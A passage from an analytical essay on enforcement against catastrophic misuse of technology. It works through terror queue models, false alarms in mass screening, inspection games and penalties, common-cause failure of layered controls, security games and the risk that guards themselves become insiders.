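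Kaplan illustrated this with suicide bombings in Israel. Between 2000 and 2007 an average of 19 a year succeeded, and unpublished figures from the Israel Security Agency suggest the authorities stopped another 66 a year, or 78 per cent of the total. The number of undercover teams is secret, so Kaplan assumed 50. He also assumed that a bombing took three months to prepare, resolving a case took about three weeks, and only one suspected plot in ten was real. With these inputs, about 4 teams are working on real plots at any time, 37 are following false leads, and fewer than 9 are free to search.

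If the same 50 teams had no false leads to follow, the model implies that they would stop about 95 per cent of bombings, and 4 or 5 a year would succeed instead of 19. The size of this gain depends on Kaplan's guess, made without data, that nine in ten leads were false.

False leads become far more numerous when a regime watches everyone. Suppose a system screens all 8 billion people for 1,000 plotters, flagging 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 990 plotters and raise about 8 million false alarms, or about 8,000 for each plotter found. The system is accurate by most standards, but false alarms far outnumber plotters because the *base rate*, the share of plotters in the population, is one in 8 million. For half of those flagged to be plotters, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 8 million.

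If each investigating team could resolve 16 cases a year, the pace Kaplan assumed for Israel, clearing the 8 million cases from a single screening within a year would take 500,000 teams. If the software in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, officers would face 8 million false alarms a day.

Real agencies face a similar problem. The FBI documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007, according to a 2008 Justice Department audit quoted in Kaplan's (2026) lecture slides, also titled *Terror Queues*. The overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. At the rate in Kaplan's sample, about 12 jihadi plots would have ended in that period, or one for every 9,000 reports. This comparison is loose because the reports covered every kind of terrorism and several could concern the same plot. Kaplan also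 notes that American no-fly lists produced well-known false positives, including Senator Ted Kennedy and Nelson Mandela.

Further screening can remove false alarms, but it also misses more plotters. Suppose everyone the imaginary system flags takes a second test with the same error rates, and everyone flagged again takes a third. If the tests err independently, about 8 innocent people and 970 of the 1,000 plotters remain flagged at the end. The regime would then miss 3 per cent of plotters, when it can afford to miss only 0.4 per cent. The tests would probably not be independent either, since a chemist whose purchases trigger one test may trigger all three.

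Automated analysis could change three things in Kaplan's model: how quickly agents find plots, how often false leads distract them, and how long each false lead occupies them. Kaplan's data come mostly from investigations by human agents and informants up to 2011, so they don't show which of these three software improves, or by how much. His equations imply that if software let the 50 Israeli teams dismiss false leads ten times faster, they would stop about 93 per cent of bombings without getting any better at spotting real plots. This assumes that the teams never dismiss a real plot by mistake, but pressure to clear cases quickly makes such mistakes more likely.

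### Plotters who adapt

Kaplan assumes that plotters start plots at a fixed rate and never change their methods. Even a change unrelated to the agents can mislead an agency for a while. In one of Kaplan's simulations, the rate of new plots jumps from 100 to 150 a year without the agency's knowledge. A year later, there are on average 64 or 65 undetected plots, but the agency's estimate averages 56.

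The larger omission is how plotters respond to surveillance. Kaplan remarks that spreading false information is a good strategy for terrorists because it raises the number of false leads. In *Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017), terrorists choose their rate of attack over time while the government chooses its staffing. Terrorists in the model gain when many agents are busy, since busy agents can't detect new plots. This gives plotters a reason to launch many attempts together, including some they expect to fail.

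Groups can also make themselves harder to find by staying small. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) considers surveillance that detects each link between members with probability *p*. A group in which everyone knows everyone is very likely to be caught once it has about 1/(2*p*²) members. That means 50 people at a *p* of 10 per cent and only 12 or 13 at 20 per cent, so doubling *p* forces groups to shrink to a quarter of their size. This would help greatly against a weapon that takes 50 people to build, but watching links achieves little against one that a single person can build, because that person need not contact anyone.

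Removing the best-connected members can badly weaken a terrorist network, but according to *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, the effect may be temporary because the remaining members take on new roles and rebuild their connections. Kaplan's equations assume that a plot is gone for good once police break it up. If some of the plotters start again, α rises with every incomplete arrest, and the number of plots depends partly on how the regime treats the people it has already caught.

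## Inspection and punishment when the other side responds

In most of Kaplan's models, plotters start plots at a fixed rate, no matter how likely agents are to find them. Many violators would respond to the risk of being found, as the kiln owner does, and inspectors respond to violators in turn. Inspection games model both responses. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir trace the field to the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s. Analysts have since applied such games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

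### The two-by-two game

An owner who breaks the rule gains *g* if the inspector stays away and loses *F* if she catches him. A visit reduces her payoff by *k*. A violation she misses harms society by *L*, and she counts that harm as her own loss. We assume for now that a visit always exposes a violation in time to prevent the harm. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first and the owner's second.

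| | Owner complies | Owner violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −*k*, 0 | −*k*, −*F* |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −*L*, *g* |

If the inspector visits with probability *p*, the inspected party gains (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average by violating, which is zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*). If the inspected party violates with probability *q*, the inspector loses *qL* on average by staying away and *k* by visiting, so she is indifferent when *q* = *k*/*L*. These two probabilities form the only equilibrium, and each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs.

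Suppose *g* = 1, *F* = 4, *k* = 1 and *L* = 100. The inspector visits on 20 per cent of days, and the inspected party violates on 1 per cent. If parliament then raises the penalty *F* to 9, visits fall to 10 per cent of days, but violations stay at 1 per cent because neither *k* nor *L* has changed.

The higher penalty doesn't save society money either. At the lower penalty, visits cost 0.2 a day and missed violations cost 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8. At the higher penalty, they cost 0.1 and 0.9, so the total is 1 in both cases. But the inspector now catches one violation in ten instead of one in five, so the higher penalty makes things worse if a single missed violation could end civilisation.

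### Do penalties affect crime?

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), where he accused economists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat a thinking opponent like the weather. Police patrol less when drivers keep to the speed limit, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people stay indoors. He concluded that heavier penalties leave the crime rate unchanged in equilibrium and only reduce enforcement. The same holds for welfare measures that make obeying the law more rewarding. To reduce violations, a government has to change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

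As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the data too weak to confirm that penalties deter. Data that weak also cannot show that penalties have no effect, and later field studies have produced conflicting results.

One reply is that the penalty often enters the inspector's payoffs too. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector keeps the fine, and when she misses a violation she loses only what the violator gains. If visits always expose violations, the equilibrium violation rate is then *k*/(*g* + *F*). With the numbers above, it falls from 20 to 10 per cent when *F* rises from 4 to 9. But if she keeps the fine and loses 100 when she misses a violation, the same rise in *F* lowers the rate only from 0.96 to 0.92 per cent. The reply therefore matters for speeding tickets but hardly at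 all for catastrophes. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, likewise calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent.

In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics with two more complex models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly and one with more than two strategies. Both gave the same result as before.

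Real people deviate somewhat from the equilibrium. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants play the game for money. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check on a player and earned 10 for catching a thief. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. In equilibrium, the heavier punishment would cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave theft at 50 per cent, but in the experiment both fell. According to Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, a preliminary analysis of the same experiments, the heavier punishment lowered theft by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15.

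Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not perfectly rational. When punishment rose, inspectors cut their inspections by less than perfectly rational players would have, and thieves noticed and stole less. But participants played only 15 rounds at each level of punishment, and Tsebelis accepts that heavier penalties may reduce crime for a while before the police adjust. The experiment therefore does not refute his claim about the long run, though it is unclear whether a regime for a fast-changing technology would ever reach the long run.

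In another experiment, inspectors did the opposite of what Tsebelis predicts. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take money meant for the German Red Cross and another chose how likely detection would be. When a person rather than a computer had set the penalty, enforcers chose a higher chance of detection when the penalty was higher. But the potential takers expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty was. The groups played only once, so the enforcers couldn't relax after a spell of good behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a government can't rely on people to infer from a harsh penalty how closely it is watching, and has to tell them separately in a way they believe.

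### Binding the inspector

The paradox depends on the inspector being free not to inspect once owners comply. Inspector leadership, the commitment described earlier, removes that freedom. The game theorist Michael Maschler introduced it into inspection games in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a simplified proof.

The owner is indifferent at exactly 20 per cent, but he complies even then in the only equilibrium, because the inspector could always announce a slightly higher rate. If she commits to 21 per cent to be safe, violations fall from 1 per cent of days to none, and the total cost falls from 1 a day to 0.21. Higher penalties also become useful again. With *F* at 9, she needs to visit on only 11 per cent of days, which reduces the cost to 0.11 a day.

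Tsebelis claimed that his result also holds when the police move first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to patrol less. This is true if the police can later change their patrol rate. Von Stengel assumes they can't, which accounts for the whole difference between the two results.

An inspector can commit herself by letting a randomising device, which others can check, decide each day whether she visits. The owner can't do the same, since he can't openly announce that he will break the law. Keeping this commitment is hard because, if it works, inspectors find nothing year after year, and there is a reason to cut visits at every budget review. Bonuses for catching violators would make this worse, because inspectors would earn nothing from them in a fully compliant industry. Their pay would have to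 depend on the visits they make.

### A few inspections over many periods

Most inspectorates have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year, and the people they inspect can keep track of how many remain. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this in 1962 as a game in which an inspector has *m* visits for *n* periods, and an owner who sees each visit chooses when to violate. Von Stengel extended the game to several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft provides the last of the material needed for a bomb.

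The smallest case has two periods and one visit. Using *g* = 1 and *F* = 4 again, suppose the inspector visits in the first period with probability *p*. If the owner violates at once, his average payoff is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*. If he waits, he gets 1 when she has already used her visit and 0 when she has not, because she is then certain to visit in the second period. His average payoff from waiting is therefore *p*. The two payoffs are equal when *p* = 1/6, so she keeps her visit for the second period five times out of six.

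Longer games reduce to shorter ones in the same way, since each period leaves a game with one period fewer. Writing *b* for *F*/*g* and C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, von Stengel defines

*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0)*b*ᵐ + C(*n*, 1)*b*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *m*)

and shows that the inspector should visit in the first period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). She then applies the formula again to the periods and visits that remain. If she is bound to this schedule, the owner complies as long as she has any visits left. Once she has used the last one, he violates safely. For an owner who intends a single violation, the chance that this happens is C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*). The table applies the two formulas to ten periods.

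| Visits for ten periods | Chance of a visit in the first period | Chance that the owner eventually violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.3% |

Two visits in ten periods mean that the inspector visits in 20 per cent of periods, which was enough for deterrence in the single-period game. In the ten-period game, the chance of a violation is still 36 per cent, because the owner can wait until both visits have been used. If the inspector instead has a 21 per cent chance of visiting in every period, whatever has happened before, she deters him throughout and makes only 2.1 visits on average. She needs some spare capacity because the number of visits varies, but she would have to make more than five in less than 1 per cent of ten-period runs. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could fix an overall frequency instead of a number of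 visits.

His schedule depends only on how many periods and visits are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing whether she has already missed a violation. This holds as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it.

### When visits miss violations

Suppose a visit exposes a violation only with probability *d*. Violating then earns *g* − *pd*(*g* + *F*), and deterrence requires an inspection rate of at least *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)). Kolokoltsov and colleagues use the same formula and the condition that keeps the rate below 1. With *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, the inspector must visit on 40 per cent of days if *d* is 0.5 and on 80 per cent if *d* is 0.25. If *d* is 0.15, the formula gives 133 per cent, so the owner would violate even if the inspector came every day. Raising the penalty *F* to 9 would lower the required rate to 67 per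 cent.

An inspectorate may also punish the innocent. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, treat false alarms and missed violations as the two errors of a statistical test. False alarms weaken deterrence because honest owners also risk punishment. If a visit to an honest owner wrongly leads to the full penalty with probability *a*, the required inspection rate rises to *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*) − *aF*). With *d* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.1, the inspectorate must visit on 48 per cent of days instead of 40. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that an inspector who commits to a strategy in advance can still induce compliance despite such errors, under reasonable assumptions.

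### How far punishment can replace inspection

The economist Gary Becker (1968) treated crime as a rational choice in which the offender compares the gain with the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A government can then get the same deterrence from rare inspections and a large penalty as from frequent inspections and a small one. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to the state, so the large penalty appears cheaper. In the kiln example, a penalty of 99 would let a bound inspector visit on little more than 1 per cent of days. Tsebelis agrees that penalties can replace inspections, but denies that they reduce crime when the inspectors are free to respond.

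Real offenders may not trade off the certainty and severity of punishment so smoothly. Friehe and colleagues note that a prominent body of research finds the certainty of being caught often deters more reliably than the severity of the punishment.

George Stigler (1970) saw another problem with making every penalty as large as possible, which is that someone who has decided to commit a crime then has no reason to choose a lesser one. Economists call such a reason *marginal deterrence*. Suppose an owner can keep an unregistered kiln, worth 2 to him, or rebuild it into a weapon for a buyer, worth 3. Inspectors come on 20 per cent of days, and if they catch him he loses the gain and incurs a penalty of 4 for either offence. He expects 0.8 from keeping the kiln and 1.6 from rebuilding it, so he builds the weapon. Raising the penalty for rebuilding alone to 9 cuts the 1.6 to 0.6, and he keeps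 the unregistered kiln instead. Leaving the penalty at 4 but looking for rebuilt kilns twice as often would also deter him from rebuilding, by cutting the 1.6 to 0.2.

Steven Shavell, who works on the economics of law, pointed out that a penalty can't exceed what the offender has to lose. A firm with assets of $10 million has the same reason to avoid a $10 million accident as a $10 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. Prison raises this limit but doesn't remove it. If *g* is the gain from an undetected violation and *W* is the most an offender can lose, the inspection rate can't safely fall below *g*/(*g* + *W*), however severe the law is on paper. Many simultaneous violations might also prevent the state from carrying out its threat.

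### Offenders whom no penalty deters

None of this works on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because Becker's trade needs a penalty that matters to the offender. Suppose someone values success 250 times as much as he fears the worst punishment available. The inspection rate needed to deter him is 250/251, or 99.6 per cent. This happens to be the share of attempts that a regime would have to stop under Sotos's inputs, so deterring him would take as much inspection as stopping him.

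Marginal deterrence fails against an attacker who wants a catastrophe, because no lesser crime gives him what he wants. Shavell's limit on deterrence by punishment is tightest here, since the attacker may expect to die in the attempt and no longer values anything the state could take from him. If he succeeds, there may also be no court left to try him.

von Stengel's game includes a case close to this one, in which an inspector who catches a violation stops it but imposes no further penalty. The best schedule then treats every selection of *m* periods out of *n* as equally likely, and an owner who intends one violation succeeds with probability 1 − *m*/*n*. To stop 99.6 per cent of such violations, the inspector has to be present in 996 periods out of every 1,000.

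Slow preparation makes the task easier. If rebuilding a kiln takes ten days and police need two days to act on a report, visits in the first eight days are early enough to be useful. An owner with *g* = 1 and *F* = 4 stays honest if the chance of at least one visit in those eight days exceeds 20 per cent. Visiting on slightly less than 3 per cent of days is enough to achieve this. To catch 99.6 per cent of the attackers who can't be deterred, the inspector has to visit on 50 per cent of days, about 18 times as often. If each visit independently misses half of the violations, she has to visit practically every day to catch the same share. She must also visit every owner at this rate, because she doesn't know which of them can't be deterred.

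Tsebelis called it a fallacy to assume that an opponent won't respond to inspection, but here that assumption is partly right. Inspection may have no effect on how many people want to end civilisation. Those people can still choose when and where to act, so the inspector has to keep her visits unpredictable.

Penalties remain useful against the people around an attacker. A shop that sells kiln parts off the books wants to stay in business. If it gains 1 from an unrecorded sale and loses 4 when caught, test purchases on 21 per cent of days are enough to deter it. The attacker then has to make the parts himself, which takes longer and gives Kaplan's agents more time to find him.

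### Licensing beforehand or punishing afterwards

A society can let people use a technology freely and punish those who do harm, or it can require permission first. Punishing afterwards costs the state less when harm is rare, because it deals only with the few who cause it. Regular users may also know a technology's risks better than officials do, and having to pay for damage gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But punishing afterwards works only if the state can find the offender, the offender can pay, and the victims can recover. Shavell treated inability to pay as one of the main reasons to regulate risky activities in advance.

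Suppose one of 10,000 kiln owners would cause harm *H* if unchecked, and a licence check costs 1 per owner and would stop that person half the time. Licensing costs 10,000 and prevents *H*/2 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile once *H* exceeds 20,000. Even then, the state could skip the checks and rely on the threat of a lawsuit if the owner could pay for the damage and cared about the money. For a catastrophe, *H* is more than anyone could pay and the person most likely to cause it doesn't care about money, so licensing is the better choice even when the check is quite poor.

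A licence requirement also creates an earlier offence, owning a kiln without permission, so police can act perhaps years before a disaster. Without the requirement, they may have nothing to act on until somebody starts rebuilding a kiln, ten days before. Most unlicensed owners will be careless or greedy, and a moderate penalty deters them. The penalty should stay moderate for Stigler's reason. If owning an unlicensed kiln carried the same sentence as preparing an attack, a hobbyist who had missed the deadline would have a strong reason to hide his kiln rather than hand it in. States that inspect one another face a similar choice between early limits and later punishment, but have no common court to impose either.

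Licensing is weakest against applicants with clean records. A member of the residual who has never broken a law looks like any other engineer, and a licence gives him legal access to the kiln. Regulators therefore have to combine the check with other controls, such as visits after the licence is granted and limits on how many parts one owner can buy.

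## How several controls strengthen or weaken one another

Suppose an attacker has to get past three controls to turn a kiln into a weapon: a licence check, a limit on sales of parts and a visit to the workshop. If each control misses 10 per cent of attackers and they fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of attackers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three. Together the controls then stop 99.9 per cent, more than the 99.6 per cent that Sotos's inputs require. But all three may rely on the same register of names, so one forged identity could defeat them all. If a tenth of each control's failures have such a shared cause, about 1.07 per cent of attackers get through, more than ten times as many as when the controls fail independently.

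### Failures with a shared cause

The 1.07 per cent comes from the simplest model of common-cause failure. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of documentation for reliability software, describes this model, which assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. β is the fraction of a control's failures that are shared. Here each control fails 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.1, so the shared cause defeats all three controls 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cent of the time. Each control also fails separately 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that all three do so at once, 0.09³, adds about 0.07 per cent.

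A fourth control with the same weakness would lower the total only to 1.01 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below 1 per cent. To miss only 0.4 per cent with three controls, the regime would have to cut β to about 3 per cent. Giving one control its own register might therefore achieve more than adding several controls that use the existing register.

Nuclear engineers estimate these fractions from records. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* (CCF means common-cause failure) draws on 15 years of equipment failure reports. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components that are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause is likely to affect them all. Analysts then count how many components failed in each event. Suppose groups of three pumps had 100 failure events, of which 94 affected one pump, 3 affected two and 3 affected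 all three. That makes 109 pump failures, 9 of which happened when all three pumps failed, so β is about 8 per cent.

A regime against catastrophe can't collect such a record, since it may not survive its first total failure. It would have to estimate β from near misses and from exercises in which testers pose as attackers. Assuming for lack of data that safeguards fail independently is dangerous. The US National Academies warn that this assumption generally understates the chance that all safeguards fail at once.

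Designers may also overlook the shared cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a Boeing 747 whose engines all stopped in volcanic ash and a DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems. Those failures were accidental, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for a single flaw that defeats every control, so β is probably higher for a control regime than for pumps.

### Prevention, response and resilience

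Controls are less likely to share a weakness if they work at different stages of a disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. Response in this sense begins after the damage does. The police in the kiln example try to arrive before then, so everything they do counts as prevention.

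The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone or prevents recovery. If these are 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the product is 1 per cent, and halving any of them halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times the same money could halve each probability, regardless of how many percentage points that removes. A large asteroid strike would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe whatever anyone did at that point, so they would spend nothing on that stage and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food.

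Where every layer has a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three, because each further halving of a layer's chance of failure tends to cost more than the last. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion. A budget of $3 billion could halve all three probabilities once, cutting the overall risk to an eighth, or halve one of them twice, cutting it only to a quarter. A budget of $1 billion could pay for only one halving, so it could not be spread across layers in this way. They acknowledge that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot.

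This advice concerns extinction and needs adjusting for a regime with a broader aim. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, and resilience comes too late to prevent that, so such a regime has to rely on the first two layers.

The product also leaves out interactions between the layers, which can strengthen or weaken the defences. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, but they might also hinder terrorists. One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. A terrorist attack on one airport diverted flights to another, where congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway. Two planes collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

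### Attackers who choose their route

An attacker has to get past every layer of control on a route, but needs only one route to succeed. Suppose there are three ways to obtain a rebuilt kiln, and controls stop 90 per cent of attempts by each of the first two and 60 per cent by the third. An attacker who knows this takes the third, so control effectiveness is 60 per cent, and would stay there even if the first two figures rose to 99 per cent. If attackers did not know the original figures and chose at random, the regime would stop 80 per cent of attempts.

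*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses how a government should divide its resources when attackers respond in this way. In the basic case, where protecting one site does nothing for the others, the government should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Suppose a successful attack would do damage of 100 at one laboratory and 40 at another, and each guard lowers the chance of success at a site by 10 percentage points, starting from 100%. The first six guards should all go to the larger laboratory, because it remains the better target until all six are in place. After that, the government should keep the expected damage at the two sites equal. With 13 guards, it should place eight at the larger laboratory and five at the smaller, which leaves an expected damage of 20 at either site. With seven and six, the attacker could expect to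 do damage of 30 at the larger laboratory.

Intelligence work and border controls protect every site at once. To cut the expected damage from 20 to 10, the government would need the equivalent of three and a half more guards. A unit that caught half of all attackers before they reached any site would also halve the damage, and its cost wouldn't depend on the number of sites. This is a strong argument for the kind of detection Kaplan modelled when there are thousands of laboratories to protect.

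Powell also considers threats that are only partly strategic. Disease surveillance is a safer investment than a fence because it remains useful against natural outbreaks even if bioterrorists respond to it by choosing another target.

Visible protection can reveal which site is weak. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007), the defender knows this and the attacker doesn't. Extra guards at the weak site reduce the damage from an attack there, but they may also show the attacker where to strike. Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than protecting the weak site if weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones. The defender should then divide its guards the same way regardless of which site is weak.

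A defender with too few guards to cover every site can also move them at random. This is a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker observes them before picking a target. It extends inspector leadership to many sites. Suppose one patrol has to cover two airport terminals, and an attack would do damage of 100 at the first and 40 at the second. The patrol stops any attack at the terminal where it is stationed. If it always guards the first, the attacker does damage of 40 at the second. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin, he can expect to do damage of 50 at the first. If it still chooses at random but picks the first 71 per cent of the time, he can expect only about 29 at either.

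In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on such games and developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California. It generated random schedules for police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals, with more frequent cover where an attack would do more harm. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that we can't tell from its record how many the program deterred. Randomising can't make up for a severe shortage of guards. The patrol in the example is absent from the first terminal 29 per cent of the time, which is far too often if a single attack would end civilisation.

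There is better evidence that attackers switch methods. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents between 1968 and 1988, using a model in which each kind of attack could affect the others. Hijackings fell after American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, but other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations increased. It is hard to establish how much the detectors themselves reduced hijackings, because the United States and Cuba signed an agreement against hijacking only weeks after the screening began.

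The value of a control therefore depends on what attackers do instead. If detectors stop 20 hijackings a year and half of the plotters turn to an attack that does twice as much harm, society gains nothing. But a control regime can also succeed by shifting attackers to less harmful methods. Civilisation can survive an attacker who gives up on an engineered plague and plants a bomb.

### When different people run the controls

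No single defender runs all the controls against a global threat, and how the defenders' efforts combine affects how hard each one tries. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three cases. Usually contributions add up, but safety can also depend on the smallest contribution (the *weakest link*) or the largest (the *best shot*). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to the reliability of systems. Jhang-Li's (2006) lecture slides on Varian's model illustrate them with a walled city, where the strength of the gate represents total effort, the height of the wall the weakest link, and walls inside walls the best shot.

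In Varian's model, each party's payoff is the value it places on a working system times the chance that the system works, minus the cost of its own effort. Suppose that chance is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the combined effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. Country A values safety at 16 and country B at 4. A country that values safety at *v* wants *x* to be √*v* − 1, because beyond that point more effort costs more than it is worth to that country. A therefore wants an *x* of 3, and B an *x* of 1.

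| How efforts combine | Effort by A and B | Chance that the system works | Chance if they maximised their joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3 and 0 | 75% | 78% |
| Best shot | 3 and 0 | 75% | 78% |
| Weakest link | 1 and 1 | 50% | 68% |

Under total effort and best shot, B leaves all the work to A, and A does slightly too little because it ignores what B gains. In the weakest-link case, the country that cares less sets the level for both. A would do more, but any effort beyond B's is wasted. The 50 per cent is the best equilibrium in this case. Another is for both countries to do nothing, since neither has a reason to act if the other doesn't. But A could pay for all the extra effort B needs to reach 68 per cent and still be better off.

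Developing a vaccine or a better detector is close to a best-shot problem, since one country's success can serve everyone. Policing a technology that could be used from any country to kill billions is a weakest-link problem, since everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest controls. Rich states that fear the catastrophe most would therefore do better to pay for inspectors in poorer states than to keep adding inspectors at home.

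Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2003) studied a related problem they called *interdependent security*. An airline can screen its own passengers' luggage, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The Scottish court that tried the 1988 Lockerbie bombing case found that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 had started its journey on an Air Malta flight.

Suppose, with exaggerated odds, that a bomb would cost an airline 1,000 and that screening costs 90. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 per cent chance of a bomb from its own passengers. If its partner doesn't screen, there is also a 20 per cent chance of a bomb in a transferred bag, whether or not the airline itself screens. Screening is worth 100 to the airline if its partner screens, but only 80 if the partner doesn't, because a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only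 if the other does. Both screening and neither screening are equilibria, but each airline loses 90 in the first and an average of 280 in the second. With ten partners that don't screen, screening would be worth only about 11.

Because a civilisation, like a plane, can be destroyed only once, a state that expects a neighbour's laboratory to cause the catastrophe has less reason to police its own. More hopefully, Kunreuther and Heal also find that a few participants who take precautions can sometimes lead the rest to do the same. In their example of two airlines, a government that forces one to screen gives the other a reason to screen voluntarily.

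The incentives reverse when precautions merely divert an attacker to another target, which Enders and Sandler found can happen. A country that makes itself harder to attack then harms its neighbours, and all of them may spend too much on guarding themselves. If a catastrophe would reach everyone wherever it began, diverting the attacker protects nobody, so countries are more likely to do too little.

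### When another guard makes things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards on its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons: an added guard may cause a failure himself, guards may rely on one another, and people may take more risks because of the extra protection.

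Sagan illustrated the first reason with aircraft engines, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine failed on 1 per cent of flights and the plane could fly on any one engine, it would crash on 1 per cent of flights with one engine, 0.8 per cent with two and 1.2 per cent with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

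An insider among the guards is the equivalent of the exploding engine. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are ubiquitous in national security organisations, although any one member is unlikely to turn traitor. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Sagan and fellow nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

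The risk from insiders limits the size of a guard force. For example, suppose a facility has a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year, each guard independently misses 30 per cent of attacks, and each guard has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing the catastrophe himself. With *n* guards, the yearly risk is about 10% × 0.3ⁿ + 0.1% × *n*.

| Guards | Risk from attackers | Risk from insiders | Total per year |
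|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 0.1% | 3.10% |
| 2 | 0.90% | 0.2% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.3% | 0.57% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 0.48% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.61% |

Four guards are the safest number. A fifth would cut the risk from attackers by about 0.06 percentage points but raise the risk from insiders by 0.1. If a tenth of the guards' misses had a shared cause, four would still be best, but the total risk would rise to about 0.75 per cent.

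With four guards, most of the remaining risk comes from the guards themselves, so vetting helps more than hiring more guards. If vetting cut the insider risk to 0.01 per cent per guard, the safest number of guards would be six, the total risk would fall to about 0.07 per cent a year, and the median time to catastrophe would rise from 144 years to about 1,000. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, observes that pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks. If this doubled the insider risk to 0.2 per cent per guard, the safest number would be three.

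Bunn also points out that a larger force can be better at containing a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 probably isn't. A larger force can also have enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where one person could cause a catastrophe. Russian nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. The table assumes that any guard can cause the catastrophe alone, which these rules are meant to prevent, so it doesn't apply to a force that follows them strictly.

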